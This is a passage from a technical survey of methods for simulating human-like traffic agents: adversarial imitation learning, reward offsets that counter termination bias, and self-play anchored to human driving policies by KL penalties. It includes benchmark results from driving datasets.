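3. Each simulated step receives the surrogate reward $\tilde r = \log D - \log(1-D)$.
4. PPO updates the policy to earn more of this reward, and the loop starts again.

A discriminator can also use an irrelevant feature to tell simulated driving from recorded driving. The policy samples its actions at random, so they jitter in a way that recorded actions do not. Konstantinidis and colleagues add noise of the same size to the recorded actions so that the discriminator can't identify the simulated cars by their jitter.

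A short calculation shows what the reward measures. Let $p_H$ and $p_\pi$ be the frequencies of a pair in human and simulated driving. With equal amounts of both in training, the best possible discriminator outputs $D = p_H/(p_H+p_\pi)$, which gives

$$\tilde r = \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{p_H(o,a)}{p_\pi(o,a)}$$

The reward is positive for behaviour that the policy shows less often than human drivers do, and negative for behaviour that it shows more often. Its average over the policy's own driving equals minus the KL divergence of simulated driving from human driving. This average is zero if the policy imitates human driving perfectly and negative otherwise.

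Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, uses the discriminator as a training signal to match the policy's behaviour to the human distribution, without recovering what drivers want. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) gives the discriminator a structure intended to separate a reusable reward from the rest of its output. In practice, the two names often refer to different reward formulas, which convert the same discriminator score into different rewards.

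| Reward | $D=0.2$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ (used in some versions of GAIL) | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ (common in GAIL) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ (AIRL) | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

Konstantinidis and colleagues call their method AIRL and use AIRL's formula, but they describe an ordinary classifier that takes an observation and an action, without the structure meant to isolate a reward.

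### From one simulated driver to a hundred

Early work on highways trained one car with GAIL while the surrounding cars replayed the log. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested copies of such a policy controlling many cars together. The policy had trained among human-driven cars, but now the cars around it made the same small errors it did. This brought back covariate shift, which adversarial training is supposed to prevent, and one car's mistake could destabilise those around it.

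The remedy, PS-GAIL (PS for parameter sharing), trains one policy in all the controlled cars at once. Training added ten controlled cars every 200 rounds until there were 100. The data came from NGSIM, recordings of two Californian highways. In 20-second tests with 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded drivers than single-agent GAIL, especially late in each test, and had fewer collisions, off-road events and hard brakes. As the number of controlled cars rose, errors grew quickly under the single-agent policy but slowly under PS-GAIL.

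Sharing one policy and one discriminator assumes that all drivers have the same preferences. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers differ in how much they value smoothness or distance from other cars. Each car still acts on its own observations, so behaviour can vary with the situation, but the policy averages over cautious and hasty drivers in the same situation.

PS-GAIL still produced too many crashes, so *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) added hand-written penalties to the learned signal, a method it called reward-augmented imitation learning (RAIL). The penalty is $R$ for a collision or for being at least 10 centimetres off the road, and $R/2$ for braking at 3 m/s² or more. If several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts. A smoother version starts penalising a car half a metre from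 the road edge, or at a deceleration of 2 m/s², before it reaches the original thresholds.

Both versions reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking compared with PS-GAIL, as expected, because the reward penalised all three. The cars also stayed closer to the recorded speeds and positions. Their lane-change counts and time gaps came closer to human values too, although no penalty applied to lane changes or time gaps. Avoiding failures seems to have kept the cars in situations where imitation worked.

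The team also proved, under idealised conditions, that perfect imitation is still possible with the penalties if human drivers never do what the penalties forbid. If humans sometimes do, strict penalties remove that behaviour from the simulated traffic. Removing off-road driving is harmless, but people do brake harder than 3 m/s² in emergencies, and traffic that never does so would leave out an event that a planner needs to encounter.

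### Using the discriminator to discard bad rollouts

A discriminator can also improve simulated traffic without serving as a reward. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), developed at Waymo, uses one to select among simulations while they run. It starts 16 copies of a scene in parallel. Every two seconds it ranks them by how human the controlled cars' driving looks, drops the worse half and duplicates the rest. During training, the policy also learns from the surviving simulations.

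Selection improves individual rollouts but can make them too alike, a failure known as mode collapse. For example, if right turns are harder to simulate than straight driving, the discriminator keeps removing them. Igl and colleagues counter this by sampling a route for each car at the start and keeping it in every copy, so selection can't replace a turn with a straight path.

The table gives their results on WOMD scenes with two controlled vehicles. "Adversarial" is a variant of GAIL that sends the discriminator's gradients through the simulator's equations of motion instead of estimating them by trial and error. The last column measures the difference between simulated and logged cars in the distribution of curvature of the branches they take where lanes divide, with zero meaning the distributions match.

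| Method | Scenes with a collision | ADE | Mismatch in turns (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 3.0% | – | – |
| Cloning | 24.7% | 4.81 m | 1.3 |
| Cloning + selection | 4.9% | 4.20 m | 5.8 |
| Cloning + selection + routes | 4.9% | 3.70 m | 2.8 |
| Adversarial | 9.5% | 5.70 m | 4.1 |
| Adversarial + selection | 4.4% | 4.26 m | 5.4 |
| Adversarial + selection + routes | 4.9% | 3.86 m | 2.8 |

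Adversarial training alone cut collisions by more than half, but it also moved cars further from the log and made their turns less representative. Selection reduced collisions further and made the cloned policy nearly as safe as the adversarial one. It also increased the mismatch in the cloned policy's turns, and adding routes then reversed about two-thirds of that increase.

Selecting branches that look realistic poses the same risk to planner tests as redrawing any future that contains a collision, as the WOSAC entry did. A crash looks unrealistic whoever caused it, so selection will tend to remove the branches in which the planner crashes.

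### When crashing early pays

Many simulators end an agent's episode when it collides or leaves the road, so it receives no further reward. With the AIRL formula, this can make crashing more rewarding than continuing to drive. If the discriminator gives a car's ordinary driving $D = 0.2$, the reward for each step is $\log 0.2 - \log 0.8 = -1.39$. Konstantinidis and colleagues simulate five steps a second with a discount factor of 0.95, so ten more seconds of driving add up to −25.6. A crash so unnatural that $D = 0.001$ gives a single reward of −6.9, so the policy gets a higher total by crashing immediately.

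*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias and describes the opposite fault, survival bias, in rewards that are always positive. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that the AIRL reward is most likely to make an agent end episodes early at the start of training, when its policy is easy to tell apart from the expert. The always-positive GAIL reward avoids this problem, but it can teach an agent to circle near familiar states to keep collecting reward instead of finishing its task.

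An earlier driving model from Konstantinidis and colleagues dealt with early crashes by adding 5 to the reward at every step. How well this works depends on the discriminator.

| $D$ | Reward per step | Total over 10 s | Reward per step with +5 | Total over 10 s with +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 92 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | −26 | 3.61 | 67 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −85 | 0.40 | 7 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −128 | −1.91 | −35 |

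At $D=0.01$ the incentive to keep driving is almost gone, and below about 0.007 it reverses. A more accurate discriminator gives lower scores to the same simulated car, so $D$ can fall this low even when the driving has not got worse. Improving the discriminator can therefore produce a policy that crashes more, which makes it hard to compare two network designs fairly.

Konstantinidis and colleagues replace the constant with an offset that changes during training. They choose a target for the average reward and measure the actual average $\tilde r_{\text{mean}}(n)$ over the simulated steps of round $n$. The offset $c(n)$ has to make the shifted average equal the target, so $\tilde r_{\text{mean}}(n) + c(n) = \tilde r_{\text{target}}$, and therefore

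$$c(n) = \tilde r_{\text{target}} - \tilde r_{\text{mean}}(n)$$

With a target average reward of 9, the offset is 10.4 if the average step has $D=0.2$ and 13.6 if it has $D=0.01$. The discriminator still determines which steps earn more, but its overall strictness no longer affects how much an agent gains by staying in the scene.

### Does a constant leave the best policy unchanged?

Konstantinidis and colleagues write that adding a constant encourages survival without altering which behaviour is optimal with respect to the discriminator. That is true if every episode has the same length. If an episode ends after $T$ steps, its total reward with an offset $c$ is

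$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(\tilde r_t + c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term is the same for every policy only if $T$ is also the same. With $c=5$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the term is 40 for a car that crashes after two seconds and 92 for one that drives for the full ten seconds. The offset therefore works as a penalty for ending early, much like RAIL's explicit penalties.

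If we ignore the ten-second limit, we can estimate the loss from a crash as the average shifted reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 20 times that average. With a fixed offset of 5, the loss is 72 at $D=0.2$ but only 8 at $D=0.01$. With an adaptive target of 9, it is always about 180.

The size of this penalty can change what the policy does. Suppose that merging into a gap as a human would carries a 1% risk of a crash, while waiting for a larger gap looks less human and reduces the surrogate reward by 1 unit. If a crash forfeits 72 units, the expected loss from merging is 0.72, so merging is the better choice. If a crash forfeits 180 units, the expected loss rises to 1.8 and the policy should wait. The adaptive offset therefore sets a collision penalty in advance, and the designer has to choose its size.

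If a policy matched human driving perfectly, $D$ would be 0.5 everywhere and the surrogate reward would be zero. Only the offset would remain, so the policy could still gain by ending fewer episodes early than human drivers would. Konstantinidis and colleagues acknowledge that their offset is reward shaping that encourages survival. Recorded drivers hardly ever crash, so the conflict with imitation is usually small.

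Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning from the data the value of ending an episode. Their method adds an artificial "finished" state after every episode, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If human episodes never end in that state, the discriminator gives it a low score, and crashing leads to a long series of negative rewards. They tested the method on simulated robots, not in traffic. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the method also requires changes to the simulation environment.

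A car can also finish by reaching the end of its route. If a crash and a normal arrival lead to the same artificial state, the discriminator has to give that state the same score in both cases. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* identifies this as a general weakness when an episode can end in several ways. A traffic simulator would probably need separate end states for arrivals and crashes.

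### Results on two datasets

Konstantinidis and colleagues tested the adaptive offset on two sets of drone recordings. INTERACTION contains 38,255 trajectories from 11 places, nearly all from vehicles. DeepScenario contains 88,540 trajectories from 8 places, 44% of them from pedestrians and cyclists. Both concentrate on merges, roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights. Each simulated vehicle receives a route, and one shared policy controls all the agents for ten seconds.

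The paper also introduced a faster network. Most earlier models describe the whole scene again from each agent's viewpoint at every step. The new one describes each road user and each piece of map once, in its own coordinates, and supplies the relative positions separately, so it can reuse the map description throughout the rollout. On one GPU, it processed up to 11.9 times as many agent steps per second as the older designs.

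In the table, GraphAIRL is their earlier model, which they trained with both kinds of offset. FDE is the distance from the logged position after ten seconds. The infraction rates cover only vehicles, and the DeepScenario collisions are those with other vehicles.

| Dataset | Model | Offset | FDE | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScenario | Logs | – | 0 | 0.16% | 0.83% |
| DeepScenario | Cloning | – | 7.75 m | 14.71% | 10.51% |
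| DeepScenario | GraphAIRL | Fixed, +5 | 7.86 m | 1.09% | 0.70% |
| DeepScenario | GraphAIRL | Adaptive | 7.79 m | 0.67% | 0.61% |
| DeepScenario | New network | Adaptive | 7.09 m | 0.38% | 0.57% |
| INTERACTION | Logs | – | 0 | 0% | 0.51% |
| INTERACTION | Cloning | – | 10.28 m | 13.98% | 9.65% |
| INTERACTION | GraphAIRL | Fixed, +5 | 8.51 m | 1.38% | 0.36% |
| INTERACTION | GraphAIRL | Adaptive | 9.05 m | 0.70% | 0.30% |
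| INTERACTION | New network | Adaptive | 8.34 m | 0.38% | 0.30% |

Cloning used the same network as the model in the last row for each dataset, so the comparison isolates the training method. Adversarial training reduced collisions by a factor of nearly 40 on both datasets. On DeepScenario it improved FDE by only 9%, so an evaluation based on distance from the log would have missed most of the difference. But adversarial training on DeepScenario took 44 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 3 for cloning.

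The two GraphAIRL rows use the same network, so comparing them isolates the effect of the adaptive offset. On DeepScenario, the offset cut collisions by almost 40% and left FDE practically unchanged. On INTERACTION, it halved collisions but increased FDE by about half a metre. The team's model-selection score, which combines displacement and infractions, worsened slightly on INTERACTION, from 12.49 to 12.94. That change is smaller than the variation between training runs, but there is no sign of an overall gain on that dataset.

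The chosen targets probably explain part of the difference. The team used 9 for DeepScenario and 33 for INTERACTION, so a crash forfeits about 180 on DeepScenario and 660 on INTERACTION. They selected these values by training the new network with targets from 1 to 39. At the low end, raising the target improved both robustness and accuracy, since a car that has crashed cannot stay close to the log. Beyond a certain point, which was 9 on DeepScenario, infractions continued to fall slowly but FDE rose again. The team then used the same targets for GraphAIRL, which may have needed a lower one on INTERACTION.

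The simulated cars left the road less often than the logged ones on both datasets. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute the logged off-road events mainly to errors in the recordings. The survival incentive would also make the simulated cars leave the road less often, since a policy gains nothing by copying an event that ends its episode.

In a further experiment, they trained on DeepScenario, whose data comes mostly from Germany, and tested on INTERACTION, which also includes data from China and the United States.

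| Model trained on DeepScenario | FDE on INTERACTION | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 15.62 m | 19.69% | 13.95% |
| GraphAIRL, fixed offset | 16.05 m | 5.54% | 4.12% |
| GraphAIRL, adaptive offset | 14.44 m | 3.24% | 3.89% |
| New network, adaptive offset | 12.62 m | 0.51% | 1.11% |

The new network's collision rate is only slightly above the 0.38% it reached when trained on INTERACTION, but its FDE is about 50% higher. Its ability to avoid other cars transferred to new places much better than its ability to match how people drive there. The adaptive offset also improved GraphAIRL on all three measures in this test, so a stronger incentive to survive may be most useful in unfamiliar surroundings.

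### When every agent learns at once

In adversarial training with many agents, each update changes both how the neighbouring cars drive and how the discriminator rewards driving. PS-GAIL addressed this partly by increasing the number of cars gradually. It also trained its discriminator on driving from the three most recent rounds, so that the discriminator did not adapt only to the latest round.

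Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DecompGAIL*, identify a more specific cause of instability, which is that a car's reward also depends on how its neighbours interact with each other. If two neighbours collide, a discriminator that takes in the whole neighbourhood correctly scores the scene as unrealistic, because such collisions rarely appear in logs. A car that drove well and did not cause the collision then receives a low reward. Five neighbours form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, so this irrelevant part of the signal grows faster than the number of cars. In their experiments, giving the standard discriminator more neighbours made its scores more erratic and the resulting traffic less realistic.

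DecompGAIL scores the car's motion relative to the map separately from its motion relative to each neighbour, and gives nearby cars the most weight. Neither score can detect a crash between two other cars. Konstantinidis and colleagues may have reduced the same problem by limiting their discriminator's input to a range of 30 metres, while the policy's input covered 50 metres.

Guo and colleagues started from a cloned SMART model and trained it adversarially. It scored 0.7864 on the 2025 WOSAC test set, compared with 0.7846 for CAT-K and 0.7814 for plain SMART. Its minADE was worse than CAT-K's, at 1.42 metres against 1.31, which they attribute to matching distributions of behaviour instead of individual paths. On a validation sample, adversarial training raised the realism score by 0.0053. About 80% of that gain came from the collision feature, which rose by 0.017 and makes up a quarter of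 the score.

Removing the discriminator's scores for neighbours left the final model worse on the collision feature than the cloned model it started from (0.957 against 0.967). Removing the map score left it worse on the map features (0.880 against 0.893). Adversarial training can therefore worsen behaviour that the discriminator does not score, and may do so in exchange for a higher reward.

### A reward, or a measure of resemblance?

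Unlike a person's dislike of hard braking, the discriminator's output depends on how often the simulated car takes the action. Suppose humans creep forward in 10% of the moments when they wait at a junction. If the policy creeps in 1% of similar moments, the reward for creeping is $\log(0.10/0.01) = 2.3$. If training overshoots and the policy creeps in 20% of them, the reward falls to $\log(0.10/0.20) = -0.7$, even though human preferences haven't changed. When the policy matches humans exactly, every action gets zero reward, so a new policy trained on this final signal would learn nothing.

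Adversarial imitation therefore produces a signal that is better described as a measure of resemblance, relative to the current policy. In their PS-GAIL study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that this signal may differ greatly from what drivers optimise. Kostrikov and colleagues add that good results do not prove that the signal is very informative. In tasks where survival is most of the goal, any reward that is always positive can produce a competent policy. Large offsets raise the same doubt about the low collision rates in driving, although FDE improves at moderate targets, which suggests that the discriminator contributes too.

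AIRL's structure is meant to recover a reward that still works in a new environment, but Rahmani and colleagues doubt that recovered rewards carry over to different road layouts or traffic densities. The test from DeepScenario to INTERACTION does not settle this, because Konstantinidis and colleagues transferred the trained policy. To test the reward, they would have had to freeze the discriminator and use it to train a new policy on INTERACTION. The likelihoods from a frozen model of human driving can also serve as a reward, which at least stays fixed during training.

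For simulated traffic, a reward for resembling human driving may be enough. It can supply conventions that self-play cannot discover. If cars on the main road nearly always go first in the logs, a side-road car that pulls out in front of main-road traffic looks simulated and gets a lower reward, so nobody has to define giving way.

The difficulty lies in situations that the logs rarely contain. For an ideal discriminator, the surrogate reward splits into two parts:

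$$\tilde r = \log\frac{p_H(o)}{p_\pi(o)} + \log\frac{\pi_H(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

The first part measures how familiar the situation is, and the second how human the response is. Suppose the car ahead brakes without visible cause a hundred times as often in simulation as in the logs. When it does, the first part is −4.6 whatever the follower does. If 90% of humans would brake and the policy brakes half the time, the total reward is −4.0 for braking and −6.2 for carrying on. Braking still gets the higher reward, but a real discriminator has to learn this difference from the few logged drivers who faced such a situation.

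## Can human data keep self-play human-like?

A discriminator has to keep learning as the policy changes, so the reward it produces never settles. Self-play with an anchor policy avoids this, because the model of human driving stays frozen. The agents earn a simple reward for reaching goals without crashing, minus a penalty for departing from the anchor's action probabilities. If $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_A$ the anchor, training maximises

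$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[D\big(\pi_A(\cdot\mid o),\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $D$ is a KL divergence, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary self-play.

The penalty applies to the observations $o$ that the policy itself encounters. The anchor can give action probabilities for any of these, so it can replace the expert that DAgger needs. These probabilities are less reliable in situations unlike those in the logs, since the anchor learned only from logs. Unlike a discriminator's reward, the penalty depends only on how human the response is, not on how familiar the situation is, so a follower is not penalised merely because the car ahead braked without cause.

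The penalty can also determine which of several equally rewarding conventions the agents adopt. If human drivers on a side road usually wait, agents are penalised less for doing the same. Rahmani and colleagues consider this anchoring to human data critical for simulation, which aims for realistic rather than optimal traffic.

### Two directions of the KL divergence

Anchoring methods differ in which distribution comes first in the KL divergence. The forward version, $D(\pi_A\Vert\pi)$, averages over the anchor's actions, while the reverse version, $D(\pi\Vert\pi_A)$, averages over the learner's.

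| Learner | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Yields 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Yields 99% of the time | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Always yields | infinite | 0.69 |

The forward penalty grows without limit as the learner stops doing something people do, whereas the reverse penalty stays modest when the learner commits to one human option. The reverse penalty is stricter for actions that people almost never take. Suppose the anchor also drives over the kerb once in 10,000 times. If the learner does so a tenth of the time and splits the rest evenly between yielding and going, its forward divergence is 0.10 and its reverse divergence is 0.60.

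The choice also determines how easily the reward can overrule the anchor. For a single decision with reward $r(a)$, the best policy under the reverse penalty is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_A(a)\,\exp\big(r(a)/\lambda\big)$$

If going is worth 1 unit more than yielding and $\lambda$ is 0.1, this policy yields about once in 22,000 times, while the best policy under the forward penalty still yields about once in 21. A forward penalty therefore preserves both the variety in human driving and the anchor's mistakes.

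### HR-PPO

The idea came to driving from the board game Diplomacy, where agents anchored to human play coordinated better with human partners. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, introduced Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO), which uses the forward penalty. They trained the anchor policy by behavioural cloning on 30 minutes of driving from 200 WOMD scenes, using only the recording car because its track is cleaner than the surrounding cars' tracks. The reward was 1 for reaching the logged endpoint and 0 otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road.

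The policies were then tested on 10,000 new scenes, first with copies of one policy driving every car and then with a policy driving one car among replayed human drivers.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed drivers | Goals reached among replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned anchor | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| HR-PPO | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

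Plain self-play's collision rate tripled when it drove among replayed human drivers instead of copies of itself, which suggests that it had learned conventions the human drivers did not share. HR-PPO's rate also rose, but only to about half that of plain self-play. These averages understate the difference, because about 73% of the cars in the training scenes never crossed another car's path. Among those that did, plain self-play hit replayed drivers in 40–65% of cases, whereas HR-PPO's collision rate stayed within 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate among copies of itself.

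The benefit is specific to unfamiliar partners. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated the training with ten random seeds on 50 scenes, apparently testing each policy with copies of itself, HR-PPO collided in 5.0% of cases and plain self-play in 3.3%. The anchor's mistakes also had some influence on HR-PPO. Its off-road rate rose with the strength of the penalty, although it left the road far less often than the recorded actions did when the simulator replayed them.

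Each training run took five days to complete 140 million steps, and the policies were still improving at the end. In *Building Digital Twins via GPU-Accelerated Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Vinitsky and Cornelisse (2024) identified simulator speed as the bottleneck. Their new simulator, GPUDrive, reproduced the training ten to a hundred times faster.

### SPACeR

Chang and colleagues replaced the small cloned anchor with a tokenised traffic model trained on about 500,000 scenes and then fine-tuned with CAT-K. During training, this model receives the whole scene and its history, while the policy receives only the current scene within 50 metres. The policy can therefore use guidance from a model that has more information, then run without that model after training.

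Both networks choose from the same 200 tokens, so the program can compute the KL divergence exactly by summing over them. It also runs the large model only once per batch of experience, instead of having it generate traffic step by step. SPACeR uses the reverse KL penalty and adds a reward equal to the log-probability of the chosen action under the anchor.

The table gives WOSAC results for vehicles on a 2% sample of the validation set, with pedestrians and cyclists following the log.

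| Method | Realism score | Kinematic score | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.7 m |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.5 m |

SPACeR closes a little over half of the gap between plain self-play and CAT-K. Its policy has about 65,000 parameters and simulates 212 scenes a second on one A100 GPU, while CAT-K has 3.2 million parameters and simulates 22.5 scenes a second. SPACeR's agents also collided and left the road less often than CAT-K's. Chang and colleagues separately tested whether such traffic is useful by using SPACeR's agents to rank planners.

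SPACeR's lead over SMART is less impressive because it was measured against a weak version of SMART. This version chooses among 200 tokens five times a second, while the standard one chooses among 2,048 tokens twice a second. It trails CAT-K by 0.046, whereas Zhang and colleagues' well-tuned SMART came within 0.004 of CAT-K on a similar sample.

Some of SPACeR's advantage over HR-PPO may come from a stronger pull towards the anchor, so this comparison does not isolate the anchor's quality either. Chang and colleagues gave HR-PPO a clone trained on the full dataset and tried both directions of the KL divergence, but training became unstable above a penalty weight of 0.01. With the tokenised anchor, the weight could go up to 1.

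TerraZero used hand-written reward terms and no human trajectories, yet it matched SPACeR's realism and kinematic scores to within about 0.001, although SPACeR stayed closer to the log. On this benchmark, SPACeR's human-data anchor mainly saved the work of writing and tuning the extra reward terms.

### Why the likelihood reward adds little

Chang and colleagues trained versions of SPACeR with different signals to find out which ones mattered.

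| Training signal | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal reward + likelihood | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Goal reward + KL | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| Infraction penalties + KL | 0.74 | 4.7 m |
| Infraction penalties + KL + likelihood | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

Nearly all the improvement came from the KL penalty. For pedestrians and cyclists, removing it lowered the score from 0.729 to 0.607 and raised minADE from 2.1 to 12.8 metres.

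A short identity explains much of this result. Writing $H(\pi)$ for the entropy of the policy, which is high when it spreads its probability over many actions,

$$-D(\pi\Vert\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi_A(a)\right] + H(\pi)$$

The reverse KL penalty is therefore the likelihood reward plus a bonus for variety, except that a reward also counts effects on later steps. Without the bonus, a policy maximizes the likelihood reward by always taking the anchor's most probable action. If 60% of human drivers yield and 40% go, a policy that always yields gets an average likelihood reward of −0.51, while one that copies the human proportions gets −0.67.

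When the policy was trained with the likelihood reward alone, its entropy fell steadily. Realism improved slightly when agents always took their most probable action, but worsened when they sampled from their five most probable actions. Adding the KL penalty improved realism in both cases.

### Spiced self-play

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* scales up HR-PPO and calls the result *spiced self-play*. The team kept the small cloned anchor and the forward penalty, with a weight of 0.075, but trained for 20 billion steps instead of 140 million. That is about 63 years of driving, and it took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

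They cloned separate anchor policies from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. For comparison, they trained SMART models with CAT-K fine-tuning on similar amounts of data and also tested a published model trained on the full dataset. In the table, the policy being tested drives the car that recorded the data through 10,000 unseen scenes, while all other road users follow the log.

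| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 min | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 min | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 h | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 h | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 30 min | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 30 h | 3.3% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
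| SMART with CAT-K | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of demonstrations, the anchored policy caused a third as many collisions as plain self-play and fewer than half as many as the imitation model trained on 52 days of data. More demonstrations did not clearly reduce collisions further, since the rates of 0.6% to 0.8% lie within one another's margins of error.

The policy trained with the 30-minute anchor drove far better than the anchor alone. It reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road in 97% of scenes, compared with 37% for the anchor. Plain self-play had the same 97% success rate, because the anchored policy's lower collision rate was offset by a higher off-road rate.

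The 30-minute figure leaves out some of the human data. Self-play also used the starting position of each road user, and its final position as a goal, from up to 50,000 recorded scenes (125 hours of driving). With only ten scenes for self-play and the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate was 14%. The experiment shows that self-play can work with few full demonstrations when maps, starting points and destinations are plentiful. The goals also give the self-play agents information about the recorded future that SMART does not receive.

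The anchor made the agents drive at a more human pace. On average, plain self-play agents took 3.8 seconds to finish a scene, and anchored agents took 6.4 seconds. The average error along the recorded path fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In videos, the team saw the anchored cars leave longer gaps, cut in less and give way at junctions, but did not count these behaviours.

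Crashes also seem to have become less severe. The largest change of speed in an at-fault collision fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s, and the share of collisions above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, the published figures for plain self-play are inconsistent. The shares imply an average change of speed of at least 2.5 m/s, but the paper gives 2.1 m/s.

The advantage over the imitation model also narrowed on the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. In those scenes, the 30-minute policy caused collisions in 2.6% of tests, compared with 2.7% for the imitation model, which was trained on 52 days of data, and 4.9% for plain self-play.

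### Fewer crashes but lower realism

On the realism meta-metric, plain self-play scored 0.680, spiced self-play 0.725, and the full-data imitation model 0.755. As with SPACeR, spiced self-play collided less often than the imitation model, but its behaviour was less like the logged driving.

Anchored self-play and imitation learning teach different skills. An anchored policy experiences the results of its own mistakes billions of times and loses reward for each crash. An imitation model gets little of that practice, but it learns directly how fast people drive and how gently they brake. Self-play instead rewards arriving safely and early, and uses human habits only as a constraint.

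A policy that usually avoids rare events such as collisions already gets most of the realism score's credit for avoiding them. The collision feature has a weight of a quarter, so preventing a collision in one rollout out of twenty adds at most 0.0125. Speeds and accelerations, by contrast, count at every moment. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, kinematic features account for about 0.016 of CAT-K's 0.025 lead over SPACeR.

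Some of the shortfall may arise because the metric can penalise a sensible route that the recorded driver did not take, but the difference in pace is real. Cornelisse defines human-likeness as "blending in", meaning that a policy's behaviour is statistically consistent with human driving. A careful car that is usually several metres ahead of where a human would be does not fully meet that definition.

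It is less clear what would close the gap. The spiced self-play paper suggests that the quality of the anchor may limit realism, since the score did not improve with more demonstrations. SPACeR's results fit this explanation poorly, because replacing an anchor that scored 0.636 with one that scored 0.766 raised the policy's score only from 0.732 to 0.741. The reward for arriving quickly cannot explain the whole gap either, because SPACeR's score hardly changed without a goal reward. Another possible cause is that SPACeR's policy receives only the current moment, so it cannot tell whether a driver has been accelerating or easing off, while the realism score compares its behaviour with how the driver continued.

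### What replayed humans cannot test

Most of the evidence that anchoring makes agents compatible with people comes from tests against logs. These tests can reveal when an agent expects others to yield in situations where human drivers wouldn't. For example, if an agent pulls out of a side road expecting traffic on the main road to stop, it will collide with a replayed car that keeps going. The tests cannot show whether the agent would take its turn when a human slowed down to let it through, because replayed cars do not respond to the agent.

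Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that replayed drivers are an imperfect substitute because they do not react. An agent can do well by assuming that no other road user will react to it, which is not how people drive. The spiced self-play team also trained agents directly against replayed drivers. Those agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay tests, fewer than the anchored self-play agents, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests among copies of themselves. The agent with the fewest collisions in replay is therefore not necessarily the best one to put among drivers who react.

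Collision results also depend on how fault is assigned. In the spiced self-play tests, a car was counted as at fault only if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. This rule excuses a car that a replayed driver hits from behind, but also one that pulls out and gets hit in the side. With the 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, but all collisions fell by only about a quarter, from 2.7% to 2.0%. Collisions where the car was not at fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. Much of that rise may be because the anchored cars spent longer on the road, where replayed cars could run into them.

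Testing with IDM traffic avoids the problem of following cars that can't react, but IDM cars don't follow human conventions. On the 200 hardest scenes, the plain self-play policy caused collisions with IDM cars in 3.8% of tests, while the anchored policies ranged from 2.2% to 3.6% depending on the amount of demonstration data. The policy anchored with 30 minutes of demonstrations had a rate of 2.8%, a smaller improvement over plain self-play than it showed against replayed humans. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest testing with people driving in virtual reality, which would show how the people and the policy respond to each other.

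### New cities without new demonstrations

Human driving data from one city may also help agents in another. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tested this with a method called NOMAD in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). They cloned a policy from 3,200 nuPlan scenes in Boston, then used it as both the starting point and the anchor for self-play on maps of Singapore, with generated starting positions and goals.

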